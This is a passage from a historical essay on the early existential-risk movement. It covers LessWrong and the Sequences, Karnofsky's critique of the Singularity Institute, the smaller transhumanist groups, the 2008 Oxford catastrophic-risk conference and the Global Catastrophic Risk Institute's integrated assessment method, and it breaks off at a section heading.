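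The teaching attracted recruits. Many visiting fellows had first heard of the institute through LessWrong. In 2010 Yudkowsky began *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a serial that explored the same ideas in Harry Potter's world. According to the *Timeline of the rationality community*, the institute later asked nearly everyone who had given it more than $3,000 in 2013 how they had first heard of it, and four named the story.

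### What the essays taught

Yudkowsky wrote his main series of essays, known as the Sequences, between 2006 and 2009. They combined psychologists' experiments on bias with probability theory, with Bayes' rule at the centre. Medical testing is the usual example of the rule. Suppose one person in a hundred has a disease. A test detects 80 per cent of the people who have it, but gives a false alarm for 10 per cent of those who don't. How likely is someone who tests positive to be ill?

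Many people guess about 80 per cent. But out of 1,000 people, only 10 are ill, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 healthy people, 99 also test positive. That makes 107 positive results, of which 8 belong to people who are ill, or about 7.5 per cent. In symbols, with H for the hypothesis that the person is ill and E for the positive result:

P(H|E) = P(E|H) × P(H) ÷ P(E) = (0.8 × 0.01) ÷ (0.8 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 0.075

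After the positive result, the disease is much more likely than before, but still unlikely. A second positive result, from an independent test of the same quality, would raise the probability to about 39 per cent. A negative first result would have lowered it from 1 per cent to about 0.2 per cent, since only 2 of the 893 people who test negative are ill.

Yudkowsky made the last point in the title of an essay, *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*. If seeing something would make a belief more probable, looking for it and not seeing it must make the belief less probable, if only slightly. Other essays gave advice based on the theory. In *Making Beliefs Pay Rent* he asked readers what each belief led them to expect, and in *The Bottom Line* he warned that arguments collected after choosing a conclusion are no evidence for it. He also warned that people who learn about biases may mostly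 use the knowledge to find fault with their opponents.

Some of the advice was more mundane. LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong/Article summaries* explains that a software company that hires one or two applicants out of 200 probably isn't getting the top 1 per cent of programmers, because people who are successful and happy in their jobs are less likely to apply.

Karnofsky read most of the Sequences, enjoyed them and disagreed with very little. He did not think they showed that Yudkowsky, who wrote them, was unusually rational, just as enjoyable essays about what makes a good basketball player would not show that their writer could play. He thought Yudkowsky's admirers needed other evidence of his rationality, such as success in business or prestigious awards, and he did not find any.

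### From Overcoming Bias to LessWrong

Most of the essays first appeared on Overcoming Bias, the group blog that Robin Hanson launched in November 2006. An early version of the site listed 21 contributors, including Yudkowsky and, from Oxford, Bostrom, Sandberg and Roache. A notice on another blog that month, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), called Overcoming Bias part of the Future of Humanity Institute. Hanson planned to spend "a bit less effort on each specific topic" and a bit more on the general problem of being less biased.

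Two years later the blog was getting more than 250,000 page views a month, but both of its main writers wanted to post less. *Whither OB* (Yudkowsky, 2008) discusses finding about seven people to write one post a week each, turning the blog into a community site, or closing it and leaving the archive online. Yudkowsky preferred to keep the blog going with fewer posts and open a second site where readers could write and vote. Neither he nor Hanson had written the blog's most popular post so far, which was about a professor who put one false statement into each lecture. Many readers were sceptical of a community site. One warned that such sites attract "people who fancy themselves rational", and others expected mob rule or mentioned the poor quality of discussion on Digg and Reddit.

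Yudkowsky went ahead anyway, with software adapted from Reddit's. A test version of LessWrong went live on 26 February 2009, with only administrators able to publish posts. On 5 March, Yudkowsky opened posting to anyone whose comments had received at least 20 upvotes (Yudkowsky 2009, *Posting now enabled*). He or Hanson could also let people in temporarily. Yudkowsky's old essays moved to the new site, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's personal blog.

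Both institutes had offered to pay for the software if necessary, but it is unclear whether either had to. The introductory page, *About Less Wrong* (Yudkowsky, 2009), said that the site was "brought to you by" the Future of Humanity Institute, but that neither the institute nor Oxford University necessarily endorsed the views on it. It named the company Trike Apps as the host and did not mention the Singularity Institute. But by December 2011 the site described itself as associated with both institutes, in a passage quoted in *Futurists blogging about thinking* (2011).

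In practice, Oxford lent its name, the Singularity Institute employed the main writer, and Trike Apps ran the site. Oxford's role was probably more than nominal, because Yudkowsky said he had discussed the relation between the two sites with Hanson and "Nick", presumably Bostrom. There is no sign that either institute told members what to write. At first the site even banned discussion of the Singularity Institute and Friendly AI, which must have helped it attract people who cared about reasoning but not about AI.

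### A forum without a research staff

Members earned points, called karma, when other people voted for what they wrote. According to the introductory page, which Yudkowsky or others revised after 2009, a vote on a post in the main section was worth ten points and a vote on a comment was worth one. Members needed 20 points to post in the main section, but only two to post in a less formal discussion area. The software hid comments whose score fell to minus three, and editors chose the best posts for the front page.

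This made it easy for outsiders to take part. Nobody needed a degree or an invitation, and criticism of either institute could reach the people who ran it within hours. Kaj Sotala's comparison of the two institutes appeared on LessWrong, with Bostrom's frank reply about seeking academic funding. Karnofsky published his critique only there because he believed everyone interested would see it.

The forum was much worse at work that took months. It employed no researchers, so nobody could assign a question, pay for data or make sure someone finished what a volunteer had started. *LessWrong 2.0*, a later post about reviving the site, lists "getting direct work done" among the roles the forum could not fill. Votes were also an imperfect measure of quality. On the day open posting began, Sotala admitted that a comment's high score had made him want to vote for it too. In 2014 the moderators banned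 a member who had been harassing others with mass downvotes, and in December 2016 the site temporarily disabled downvoting.

LessWrong also depended on a small number of good writers. At its peak, between 2011 and 2013, it had more than 15,000 page views a day, nearly twice the traffic of Overcoming Bias in 2008. Then many core members stopped posting. Some were busy with new projects or with the growing community in the Bay Area, and prominent writers left for their own blogs, where they did not have to ask whether a subject was suitable for LessWrong.

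### Karnofsky's critique and the reply

People had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate the Singularity Institute. Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011, corresponded with Tallinn that summer, and published his conclusions on 11 May 2012. He declined to recommend the institute and argued that withholding money would probably do more for its mission than donating. In his summary, the institute argued that a machine vastly more intelligent than people might arrive within 20 to 100 years and would reshape the world to suit its goals, so someone had to work out in advance how to make those goals Friendly.

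Karnofsky did not believe that any theory could make such a machine safe. Even if the institute proved its design Friendly and 100 of the most qualified people in the world checked the proof, he would still put the chance of disaster above 90 per cent. He quoted Wei Dai, a LessWrong member, who pointed out that after decades of practice, cryptographers still make mistakes in their security proofs or prove something other than what they need. Karnofsky thought that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

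Karnofsky thought it would be safer to build a tool than an agent. A tool such as Google Maps calculates the best route and displays it, and the driver decides whether to follow it. An agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky argued that a general AI could work like Google Maps, and might then help people design a safe agent. In his view, the institute was encouraging the more dangerous approach by assuming that any general AI must be an agent. The closest thing to an answer he found was an earlier essay in which Yudkowsky argued that even a machine built only to answer questions needs goals to decide how to think, for example what to learn and which answers to select. Karnofsky found this vague and replied that existing software managed without such goals.

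He also thought the institute's scenario depended on too many things happening together, a problem Yudkowsky himself had warned about in detailed stories. In particular, it seemed to need a sudden jump from specialised programs to general intelligence. If specialised programs improved steadily instead, they might change the world so much that any early theory of Friendliness would be useless. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use.

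His complaints about the organisation were just as serious. It published little for its size, and its staff seemed to spend more time on LessWrong posts and rationality training than on AI. The theft suggested poor hiring or weak controls. Perhaps worst, its supporters seemed to think they were more rational than other people, so they tended to blame their critics' reasoning when an argument failed to persuade. Karnofsky still considered reducing existential risk a promising cause.

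Muehlhauser, who had read a draft, largely conceded. He agreed that some of the complaints were correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", and said the rest were incorrect but had not yet been clearly answered in writing. He put the complaint about tool AI in the second group. He and Yudkowsky both posted full replies later in the year. Yudkowsky welcomed the critique as the "second attempt to mount informed criticism" of the institute, after his debate with Hanson in 2008. That he counted only two informed critics in twelve years somewhat supported Karnofsky's point about how the institute regarded outsiders.

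The institute handed its rationality training to a separate nonprofit, the Center for Applied Rationality, held its first workshop on the mathematics of AI safety in November 2012, and sold the Summit the next month. On 30 January 2013 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Karnofsky deserves only part of the credit for these changes, since Muehlhauser had begun to speak of concentrating on research before the critique appeared. Karnofsky later co-founded Open Philanthropy, the foundation that went on to support the Oxford institute. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite "strong reservations" about the research it had reviewed. By July 2022 its grants to MIRI had passed $14.7 million, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

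MIRI worked mainly on technical research until 2023, when it began to turn towards policy and public warnings. In 2025 Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. By April 2026 MIRI stated on its website that its efforts had "failed to prevent the current emergency" and called for a halt to AI development until someone works out how to control it. LessWrong was quietest in 2016 and 2017, before a new team rebuilt the site and replaced the original version in March 2018. According to the Effective Altruism Forum, the team became Lightcone Infrastructure in 2021 and took on other projects for the rationalist community. By June 2022 the site had received more than $1.5 million from one grant-maker, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, nearly three times the Singularity Institute's whole budget for 2009.

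## Which smaller groups worked beside them, and how were they all connected?

Three smaller groups also worked on catastrophic risk in the 2000s: the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation. Each depended heavily on one or two people, and several of those people held positions in more than one group.

### A think tank with five causes

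Bostrom founded the IEET in 2004 with James Hughes, a bioethicist at Trinity College in Connecticut. Both men were active in the World Transhumanist Association, and they wanted a left-of-centre think tank to work alongside it. In a letter to supporters (IEET, 2016), Hughes explained that they kept the word "transhumanism" out of the name so that other intellectuals could take part without the movement's stigma. They also limited infighting by bringing together only transhumanists who "broadly agreed that there should be governments".

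Catastrophic risk was one of the IEET's five programmes. The others covered longer lives, rights for non-human persons, popular culture, and the effects of brain technologies on morality and spiritual life. Hundreds of organisations already worked on specific dangers such as nuclear proliferation or asteroids, but Hughes saw a gap in the study of unlikely future threats, especially from new technologies. He later admitted that the five programmes needed several million dollars. The IEET had "a couple of tens of thousands of dollars a year", perhaps a twentieth of the Singularity Institute's budget in 2009.

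Much of what the IEET published was commentary. *EMERGENCE*, its newsletter for July 2008, linked to essays on vertical farms, the right to die and a children's film about a robot, along with news about catastrophic risks (Hughes, 2008). The main exception was a peer-reviewed journal, which Bostrom and the philosopher David Pearce had founded in 1998 as the *Journal of Transhumanism*. Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks, from which some historians date the field, appeared there. According to the Journal of Ethics and Emerging Technologies' *Journal History*, the IEET took it over in November 2004. The journal has accepted about a fifth of the papers it receives and is open to subjects that other journals avoid as too speculative.

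Bostrom stepped down as the IEET's chairman in December 2011, after six years. In *Big Changes Afoot for the IEET in 2012*, Hughes (2011) wrote that his colleagues had "implored him to stay" that long, although Bostrom had more than enough to do in Oxford. In 2016 Hughes proposed dropping the IEET's catastrophic risk programme, because Bostrom's institute and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute were by then doing the work well. Hughes still leads the IEET. It was mainly an advocacy group, and the journal was its most substantial contribution to research.

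### Factories on the kitchen table

Chris Phoenix, an inventor, and Mike Treder, a former manager at technology and communications companies, founded the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology in December 2002. It focused on molecular nanotechnology, hypothetical machinery that would build objects atom by atom. In an announcement, the Center (2003) predicted supercomputers smaller than a grain of sand, weapons smaller than a mosquito and factories that would fit on a kitchen table. Phoenix described the Center's role as mainly educational.

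The founders, Phoenix and Treder (2003), pointed out in *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* that most of the frightening scenarios involved tiny manufacturing systems that ran out of control or made destructive products. They proposed building a fairly large, self-contained factory under central control instead, which they argued "would pose no inherent danger" and could be used widely. This deals with runaway machines, but people would still have to agree on who controlled the factories and what they could make. The Center therefore called for a coordinated international programme to develop the technology.

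In August 2005 Treder convened a task force on the social effects of nanotechnology. Its first members included Bostrom, the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the science fiction writer David Brin, according to the IEET's *Treder Forms Task Force to Study Societal Implications of Nanotech* (2005). Treder said progress towards desktop manufacturing was faster than when he and Phoenix started the Center. Around the end of 2008 he left to become the IEET's full-time managing director, keeping only an advisory seat at the Center. The Center seems to have faded after that. In 2016, when Hughes listed the organisations doing good work on technological risks, he credited the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute with work on nanotechnology and did not mention the Center.

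The Center came closer to research than the other two groups, because its two founders tried to work out how to make a dangerous technology safe. But nobody could test their proposals, because the technology did not exist, and the founders were unlikely to be the toughest critics of a cause they were committed to.

### Three thousand advisers

Eric Klien founded the Lifeboat Foundation in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. He had made money on the stock market and in early internet businesses, and in 1993 he had started a project to build Oceania, an independent floating city in the Caribbean. According to his biography on the foundation's *Advisory Board* page, he sold his web hosting company in October 2005 to work on the foundation full time.

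Klien's foundation wanted to protect humanity with "shields", or defences against particular dangers, and "preservers", which would help people survive if the defences failed. An archived 2006 version of Wikipedia's article *Lifeboat Foundation* mentions new vaccine methods, defences against hostile nanotechnology and self-sustaining space colonies. The founding premise was that nothing anyone could do was more valuable than making human extinction less likely. The article supports this with Bostrom's argument for utilitarians.

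The foundation's most visible product was its list of advisers. It had 221 in October 2006, including three Nobel laureates, and now claims more than 3,000. Its staff invited academics to join, including the Swedish philosopher Christian Munthe. His university announced the invitation and named Peter Singer as a fellow adviser. Klien describes his method as "assembling the largest collection of the best people he can find". He was clearly good at this, but a long list is poor evidence of how much advice anyone gave. The foundation was mostly a publicity and networking organisation, and its research plans would have needed far more people and money.

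### The 2008 book

Members of all these circles worked together on *Global Catastrophic Risks*, which Bostrom and Cirkovic edited. They conceived the book when Cirkovic was visiting Oxford in 2004, a year before Bostrom's institute opened, and Oxford University Press published it on 3 July 2008. The people the editors thanked for discussions included Hughes and "Michael Vasser", presumably the Michael Vassar who became president of the Singularity Institute in 2009.

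The book opens with a background section, then covers risks from nature, from unintended consequences and from hostile acts. Specialists wrote the chapters on supernovae, comets and nuclear war. Phoenix and Treder wrote on nanotechnology, Hanson on social collapse and Hughes on the history of apocalyptic thinking. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate who advised Lifeboat, discussed the dangers of physics experiments. In his foreword, Rees called climate change the century's "number-one environmental challenge" and worried that one fanatic might soon be able to make a lethal virus. He recommended only that we keep our minds "open, or at least ajar" about machines more intelligent than people.

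In the first of his two chapters, on bias, Yudkowsky applied well-known psychological experiments to catastrophes. In one experiment, researchers asked people how much they would pay to save migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. Groups told that the money would save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds offered an average of $80, $78 and $88 respectively. People apparently pictured a single bird covered in oil and based their offer on that image. If they treat human deaths the same way, they will hardly care more about billions of deaths than about thousands. However, the experiment was about birds and money, so it is only indirect evidence about how governments weigh disasters.

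Yudkowsky's chapter on AI warned readers not to imagine a machine as a kind of person. A powerful AI could be dangerous without hating anyone, because it might have another use for the atoms people are made of. He wrote that designers could fail by giving the machine a mistaken idea of what is good, or by having a good idea but building a machine that does something else. He illustrated the second problem with a story about army researchers who trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. It passed their tests, but only because they had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones. The story may well be a legend, but a program that learns from examples can always learn something its trainers did not intend.

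### Four days in Oxford

The institute launched the book at a conference in Oxford's business school from 17 to 20 July 2008. Bostrom believed it might be the first to consider the whole range of global catastrophic risks, according to *Will Humanity Survive the 21st Century?*, one of three dispatches by Ronald Bailey, *Reason*'s science correspondent. Bailey described the audience on the opening evening as "small, and rather dapper". Bostrom's institute had paid for Bailey's travel but set no conditions on what he wrote.

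The Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks Conference* lists 25 speakers besides Bostrom, who introduced the event. Five were staff or research associates at his institute. Hughes, Treder, Phoenix and Yudkowsky came from the other transhumanist groups. The remaining 16 were mostly academics and specialists in particular dangers, so the transhumanists were well represented but far from a majority. The table summarises ten of the talks, using the speakers' *Lecture Abstracts* (2008) and the press reports.

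| Subject | Speaker | Main point |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroids | David Morrison, NASA | Astronomers had found over 80 per cent of the most dangerous asteroids near the Earth, but no global body was responsible for stopping one |
| Comets | William Napier, Cardiff University | Debris from a broken-up comet could bring down civilisation |
| Influenza | John Oxford, London virologist | Governments had prepared well for a severe outbreak |
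| Biological weapons | Ali Nouri, Princeton University | A more centralised and automated industry could make safeguards easier |
| Nuclear war | Joseph Cirincione, Ploughshares Fund | Arsenals had shrunk, but even a regional war could damage the climate |
| Nuclear terrorism | William Potter and Gary Ackerman | Securing highly enriched uranium would make a home-made bomb much harder to build |
| Insurance | Peter Taylor, Future of Humanity Institute | Insurers could not put a price on the worst accidents with new technologies |
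| Climate change | Dave Frame, Oxford University | Claims that it threatened human existence went well beyond established science |
| Nanotechnology | Treder and Phoenix | Cheap manufacturing could start an arms race or support a world dictatorship |
| AI | Yudkowsky | A machine able to rewrite its own code might improve itself extremely fast |

Other sessions covered the distant future of the universe, the recovery of rainforests and the safety of particle accelerators. Hughes described how religious ideas about the end of the world still influence secular forecasts, and three Oxford researchers discussed how to estimate tiny probabilities. The organisers also asked participants to estimate the chances of various disasters before 2100.

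Specialists in the same field could disagree. Morrison was confident that no asteroid like the one that ended the age of the dinosaurs was on its way. Napier thought this confidence depended on having counted all the threatening objects, and he was less sure about large, rare comets and the clouds of debris they leave behind. John Oxford was especially optimistic about influenza, saying, "We can stop an outbreak for the first time in history." The following year a new H1N1 strain spread around the world, though it was much milder than the viruses he feared.

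*The End of Humanity*, Bailey's final dispatch for Reason, includes Yudkowsky's explanation that a mind running a million times faster than ours could do a year's thinking in 31 seconds. Yudkowsky wanted more mathematical research on Friendly AI, a position Bailey thought "somewhat self-serving". Phoenix and Treder opened with failed predictions, including an Astronomer Royal's remark in 1956 that space travel was "utter bilge". These examples show that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but they give no particular reason to think the experts were wrong about nanofactories.

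Bailey concluded that the greatest danger was "malicious human ingenuity". Michael Brooks, who covered the conference for *New Scientist*, concluded nearly the opposite, writing in *The end of the world is not nigh* (Brooks, 2008) that "we may never have been safer". He relied mainly on the specialists in nuclear weapons, disease and asteroids, who tended to think their own problems were manageable. He put nanotechnology and AI in a short passage on threats that nobody could quantify, whereas Bailey gave them about half of his final report. Both accounts fit the conference, since the speakers most worried about human extinction were generally talking about machines that did not yet exist.

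Brooks also reported that, according to Cirincione, the threat of nuclear war was lower than at any time in 15 years. Cirincione's abstract says instead that the prospects for *solving* the problem were better than they had been for almost 15 years. He may have said both, but a better chance of disarmament would not by itself have made the existing weapons safer. Cirincione reminded the audience that in 1995 Russian officers had mistaken a Norwegian weather rocket for an American attack and advised President Yeltsin to launch missiles.

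In his blog summary of the week, *Yaaay! We're doomed!* (2008), Sandberg reported that nearly every disagreement was about probability of some kind. People could mean the chance of a disaster in the next 50 years or at any time in the future, and an asteroid strike is very unlikely in the first sense but almost certain in the second. Hughes recalled the social side more fondly in *Some Pics from the Catastrophic Risk Conference at Oxford* (Hughes, 2008), where he wrote that the riskiest thing anyone did was to go punting with a competitive Bostrom, who nearly tipped his passengers into the river.

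### What the officials heard

On 21 July many of the speakers stayed for a workshop with British officials. Sir Crispin Tickell, a former diplomat who had given the conference's opening lecture, chaired it. Hughes, Treder, Phoenix and Yudkowsky attended, as did James Martin, who had funded Bostrom's institute. According to *Record of the Workshop on Policy Foresight and Global Catastrophic Risks* (Tickell, 2008), Bostrom suggested larger stockpiles of food, which would help after a nuclear war, a crop disease or any other disaster that interrupted trade. Hanson compared a social collapse to tripping on one stair and then falling down the whole flight.

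John Tesh of the Cabinet Office described the government's forthcoming National Risk Register. His colleagues had asked about 100 people around government which risks to include, and then had the same group agree on how serious they were. The register looked five years ahead. One participant objected that some of the greatest risks might not arrive for 15 years or more but needed preparation at once. Tesh replied that his office was free to consider longer periods, and that five years was enough to anticipate most common risks in good time.

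The workshop produced six recommendations for the government. They included more research on severe catastrophes 10 to 50 years away, tighter control of highly enriched uranium, planning for several disasters at once, an international process for assessing biological risks, and better forecasting methods, such as prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. None mentioned AI or nanotechnology. Yudkowsky, Treder and Phoenix attended but were not listed as speakers, and officials could more easily act on uranium, which already existed. Still, it was evidently easier for the transhumanists to join an academic conference than to get their main worries into advice for ministers.

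### A sequel in California

Within days of returning from Oxford, Hughes was planning a follow-up. The IEET, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology and the Lifeboat Foundation jointly held the event on 14 November 2008 at the Computer History Museum in Mountain View, California. It covered how to build a more resilient civilisation. Lifeboat's blog advertised Bostrom and Potter among the speakers and urged participants to read Bostrom and Cirkovic beforehand. Tickets cost $100, or $150 for late registration.

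Bostrom probably did not speak. The IEET's *Reports from Global Catastrophic Risks conference in Mountain View CA* (2008) lists 12 talks by 11 people, and neither he nor Potter is among them. Sandberg came from Oxford instead and gave the opening address, where he also cautioned about risk assessments. Yudkowsky spoke about cognitive biases, Treder about nanotechnology and Hughes about stronger international government. Martin Hellman, a Stanford engineer best known for his work on cryptography, analysed the risk that nuclear deterrence would fail. Another speaker proposed controlling the climate with a "weather machine" made of nanotechnology.

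Only four of the speakers, Sandberg, Yudkowsky, Treder and Hughes, had also spoken in Oxford. None of the outside specialists from July appeared, which may be largely because of distance and the cost of travel. The seminar took place the day before Convergence 08, a large gathering of futurists at the same museum. Its sponsors included the IEET, the Singularity Institute and groups that campaigned for longer lives. Transhumanists had met professional disaster researchers at the Oxford conference, but in Mountain View they were mostly with people who shared their views.

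### People and money

The organisations shared so many people that the boundaries between some of them are unclear. Bostrom directed the institute in Oxford and chaired the IEET at the same time. He had also co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. Hughes described the Oxford conference as the work of "IEET's Nick Bostrom and new IEET Fellow Milan Cirkovic", through Bostrom's institute.

| Person | Oxford institute | Singularity Institute | Smaller groups |
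|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | Director | Wrote a paper with Yudkowsky | Chaired the IEET; joined the nanotechnology task force |
| Robin Hanson | Research associate | Shared a blog with Yudkowsky | Edited the journal that the IEET took over |
| Mike Treder | Spoke at the conference | None known | Co-founded the nanotechnology centre; managed the IEET; advised Lifeboat |
| Michael Vassar | Thanked in the 2008 book | President from 2009 | Directed long-term strategy at Lifeboat |
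| Milan Cirkovic | Edited the 2008 book with Bostrom | None known | IEET fellow from 2008 |

Few researchers moved directly between the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the Singularity Institute before 2012. Carl Shulman was a research fellow at the Singularity Institute and later became an associate of the Oxford institute. Daniel Dewey, whom the Oxford institute hired in 2012, had listed the Singularity Institute as his affiliation on a 2011 paper. The two groups mostly kept in touch through conferences, Overcoming Bias and occasional joint work.

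Bostrom and Yudkowsky wrote *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* for a Cambridge handbook published in 2014, and had finished a draft by 2011. Much of it concerns ordinary problems, such as a bank's program that rejects loan applicants because of their race even though it has no data on race. They also ask when a machine would deserve moral consideration. They argue that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience should have the same moral status, even if one is made of silicon and the other of neurons. The last part deals with superintelligence. The two agreed on a good deal of philosophy in the paper, but it did not amount to a joint research programme on catastrophic risk.

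As far as anyone can tell, the organisations had fewer donors in common than people. James Martin funded much of the Oxford conference, as well as the institute that organised it. Six of the 25 speakers had his name in their job title or the name of their workplace, including Potter, who ran a centre on nuclear proliferation in California. Bostrom thanked both Martin and Lou Salkind for "visionary support". The Singularity Institute relied on other donors, such as Peter Thiel and Jaan Tallinn. Hughes complained in 2016 that Thiel's philanthropy "has dominated futurist organizations", though Hughes's own organisation can't have received much of it.

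The two institutes may have shared donors in the early years, because the Oxford institute's largest private donor in 2008–09 was anonymous. The first clear case came in 2015, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Tallinn had helped to found, distributed money from Elon Musk to projects at both institutes. Open Philanthropy began making grants to both soon afterwards.

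## Why was the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute founded, and how did it differ?

Seth Baum attended the Oxford conference in July 2008 while studying for a doctorate in geography at Pennsylvania State University. He had degrees in optics and electrical engineering, and he had run a blog on utilitarianism. Its readers convinced him that his ethical views implied a focus on the biggest risks, as Ashley reports in *Aftermath* (2015). Baum thought the conference did an excellent job of bringing disciplines together. That October he published a newspaper article calling for an "integrative assessment" of catastrophic risk, according to the news log on his website, *Updates* (Baum, 2026).

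Baum knew the transhumanist groups well. He joined the Lifeboat Foundation's advisory board around the start of 2009, and he and Ben Goertzel, the Singularity Institute's former director of research, surveyed AI researchers. But he wrote in 2010 that he was not a transhumanist, and he looked for colleagues elsewhere. In 2010 and 2011 he helped organise sessions on global catastrophic risk at the annual meetings of the Society for Risk Analysis, the main professional body for people who estimate and manage dangers of all kinds. He met Tony Barrett, a risk analyst at a consulting firm in Washington, at one of the society's conferences. The two founded the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) in 2011, and Baum announced it on 13 December.

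### What they thought was missing

When readers of the Effective Altruism Forum later asked why he had not joined an existing institute, Baum (2015) replied that he and Barrett had seen none capable of working "across all the risks with rigorous risk analysis". In GiveWell's *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), he had said that authors such as Bostrom, Rees and the American judge Richard Posner surveyed the possible disasters without carefully analysing their probabilities. Baum knew of no credible estimate of the total chance of a global catastrophe in the next decade or two. He also saw little research on questions that cut across the risks, such as where to spend limited money.

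The complaint about probabilities was a fair criticism of the best-known estimates. Bostrom had called his 25 per cent a subjective opinion, and Baum said that Rees's 50 per cent depended on many details nobody understood well. The complaint was less fair to the Oxford institute as a whole, whose researchers had published papers on how to estimate the chances of unprecedented disasters. Baum was modest about his own alternative, telling GiveWell that it was not yet clear whether more research across the risks would be worthwhile, but that it was worth trying to find out.

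By 2015 he described a loose division of labour in which the Oxford institute developed fundamental theory and GCRI made the ideas more practical. MIRI did technical research on AI, which GCRI did not attempt. The group most similar to GCRI was the new Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, whose first postdoctoral researchers had not yet arrived.

### No university and no office

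GCRI has no university host. It operates as a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a charity that acts as its fiscal sponsor, so American donors can deduct their gifts from tax. In 2015 it had no office, and its researchers worked together remotely. Baum said that a small base of funding kept GCRI running. Barrett kept his consulting job. Volunteers did much of the work, and some were academics who could treat it as part of their normal jobs.

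This spared GCRI the kind of bureaucracy that later helped to close the Oxford institute, and it kept costs low. But it also left GCRI without the prestige of a university. Baum told GiveWell that the founders of the Cambridge centre were using their university's name to attract important people and publicity.

### Asking what people are willing to do

Baum thought there was little point in analysing risks unless the results influenced decisions. When a forum reader asked for GCRI's most impressive achievement, he named its contacts with people who worked on nuclear weapons, including talks at the United Nations and at think tanks in Washington. He said much of the best work happened in private conversations. On AI, he similarly advised meeting the researchers and their funders and asking what they were willing and able to do. The nuclear weapons contacts show that GCRI had access, but Baum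 did not name a decision that it had changed.

Baum tried to persuade people in the insurance industry to cover global catastrophes, but concluded that it "just can't be done" because companies could not make money from it. He had more hope for governments, which don't need to make a profit. One of his colleagues had championed the subject inside the US Department of Homeland Security, which also paid for some of GCRI's research.

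In *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum and Barrett (2018) explain how such conversations can change the analysis. If officials cannot take an action, the analyst can drop it from the list. If they can but are reluctant, the analyst counts the time and money needed to persuade them among the resources the action requires.

### One study for all the risks

Integrated assessment was the institute's most ambitious idea. It asks what the risks are, how big they are, which actions could reduce them, and by how much. Baum declined to rank the risks themselves, partly because they affect one another and partly because a smaller risk may be easier to reduce. He wanted to rank the actions. Baum and Barrett measure the expected cost-effectiveness of an action *a* as follows:

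ECE(*a*) = X × (P₀ − Pₐ) ÷ C

P₀ is the probability of a global catastrophe without the action, Pₐ is the probability with it, C is the cost, and X is the severity of the catastrophe. X may be astronomically large, but it cancels out when comparing two actions, so the analyst doesn't have to calculate the value of the whole future.

Suppose a funder has $10 million. One project would use all of it and cut the probability of catastrophe by five in 10,000. Three smaller projects would cost $3 million each and cut the probability by two in 10,000 each. Together, the smaller projects would cut it by six in 10,000 for $9 million, so the funder should choose them, provided their effects add up. Mathematicians call this kind of choice a knapsack problem, after a traveller who must choose the most valuable set of things that fits in a bag.

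The main reason to study the risks together is that effects often don't simply add up. When one action works against several dangers, it matters less which is the most likely. A store of food, for example, would help after any disaster that blocked the sunlight, whether a nuclear war, an asteroid impact or a volcanic eruption. GCRI's Dave Denkenberger and the engineer Joshua Pearce looked for food that needs no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead trees.

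The formula also treats every global catastrophe as equally severe. Baum and Barrett admit this, but it is a large simplification, because a disaster that kills everyone is very different from one that humanity recovers from. They argue that other authors have made the opposite mistake. Derek Parfit, for example, held that the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of people is much smaller than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Baum and Barrett reply that the surviving 1 per cent might never rebuild, so the two wars could be comparably bad. This reply works better against Parfit than against Bostrom, because Bostrom's definition of existential risk already includes a permanent collapse.

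They also criticise Bostrom for dismissing the 1918 flu and the world wars on the grounds that these barely show on a graph of world population. Even a small loss becomes enormous if it lasts for a billion years. They therefore leave open whether it is better to save one life for certain or take a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction. About 7.5 billion people were alive when they wrote, so the gamble would save three-quarters of a life on average, and the case for it depends on counting future generations. But saving one person might also have lasting effects, and nobody knows how to compare the long-term effects of the two choices.

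### Nuclear explosives against asteroids

An action can also reduce one risk while increasing another. Baum studied an example in a 2019 paper, which he summarises in GCRI's *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection*. A nuclear explosion might deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. But the device would be physically the same as a nuclear weapon, and a programme to keep such devices ready might hinder disarmament or make nuclear war more likely.

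Someone who worked only on asteroids would count the first effect and might easily miss the second. An integrated assessment has to subtract the second from the first. If the programme cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic impact by one in a million but raised the yearly chance of an equally destructive war by two in a million, it would make the world more dangerous. These figures are illustrative, because Baum did not reach a firm estimate.

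The effect on asteroid risk is easier to assess. Scientists understand impacts fairly well, and other ways of deflecting an asteroid might be enough for many missions, which reduces the benefit of having nuclear explosives. The effect on war is much harder to judge, because nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive but may also deter countries from starting one, and experts disagree about which effect is greater. Baum thought a deflection programme would tend to increase the total risk, but he had low confidence in this judgement.

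The method did not settle the question, but it showed that the answer depends mainly on how nuclear weapons affect the risk of war, which further research on asteroids would not resolve. Baum mentions other cases with the same difficulty. Nuclear power can limit climate change but may help nuclear weapons spread, and a world government might prevent wars but could become a tyranny.

GCRI made integrated assessment its flagship project in early 2015, after Baum decided the institute had spent too much time on an "ad hoc, unfocused mix of projects". In 2018 he and Barrett still presented the assessment as a concept with some initial work. The individual studies are useful, but they fall well short of the single comparison of all risks and remedies that both men wanted.

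### Reducing risk without the far future

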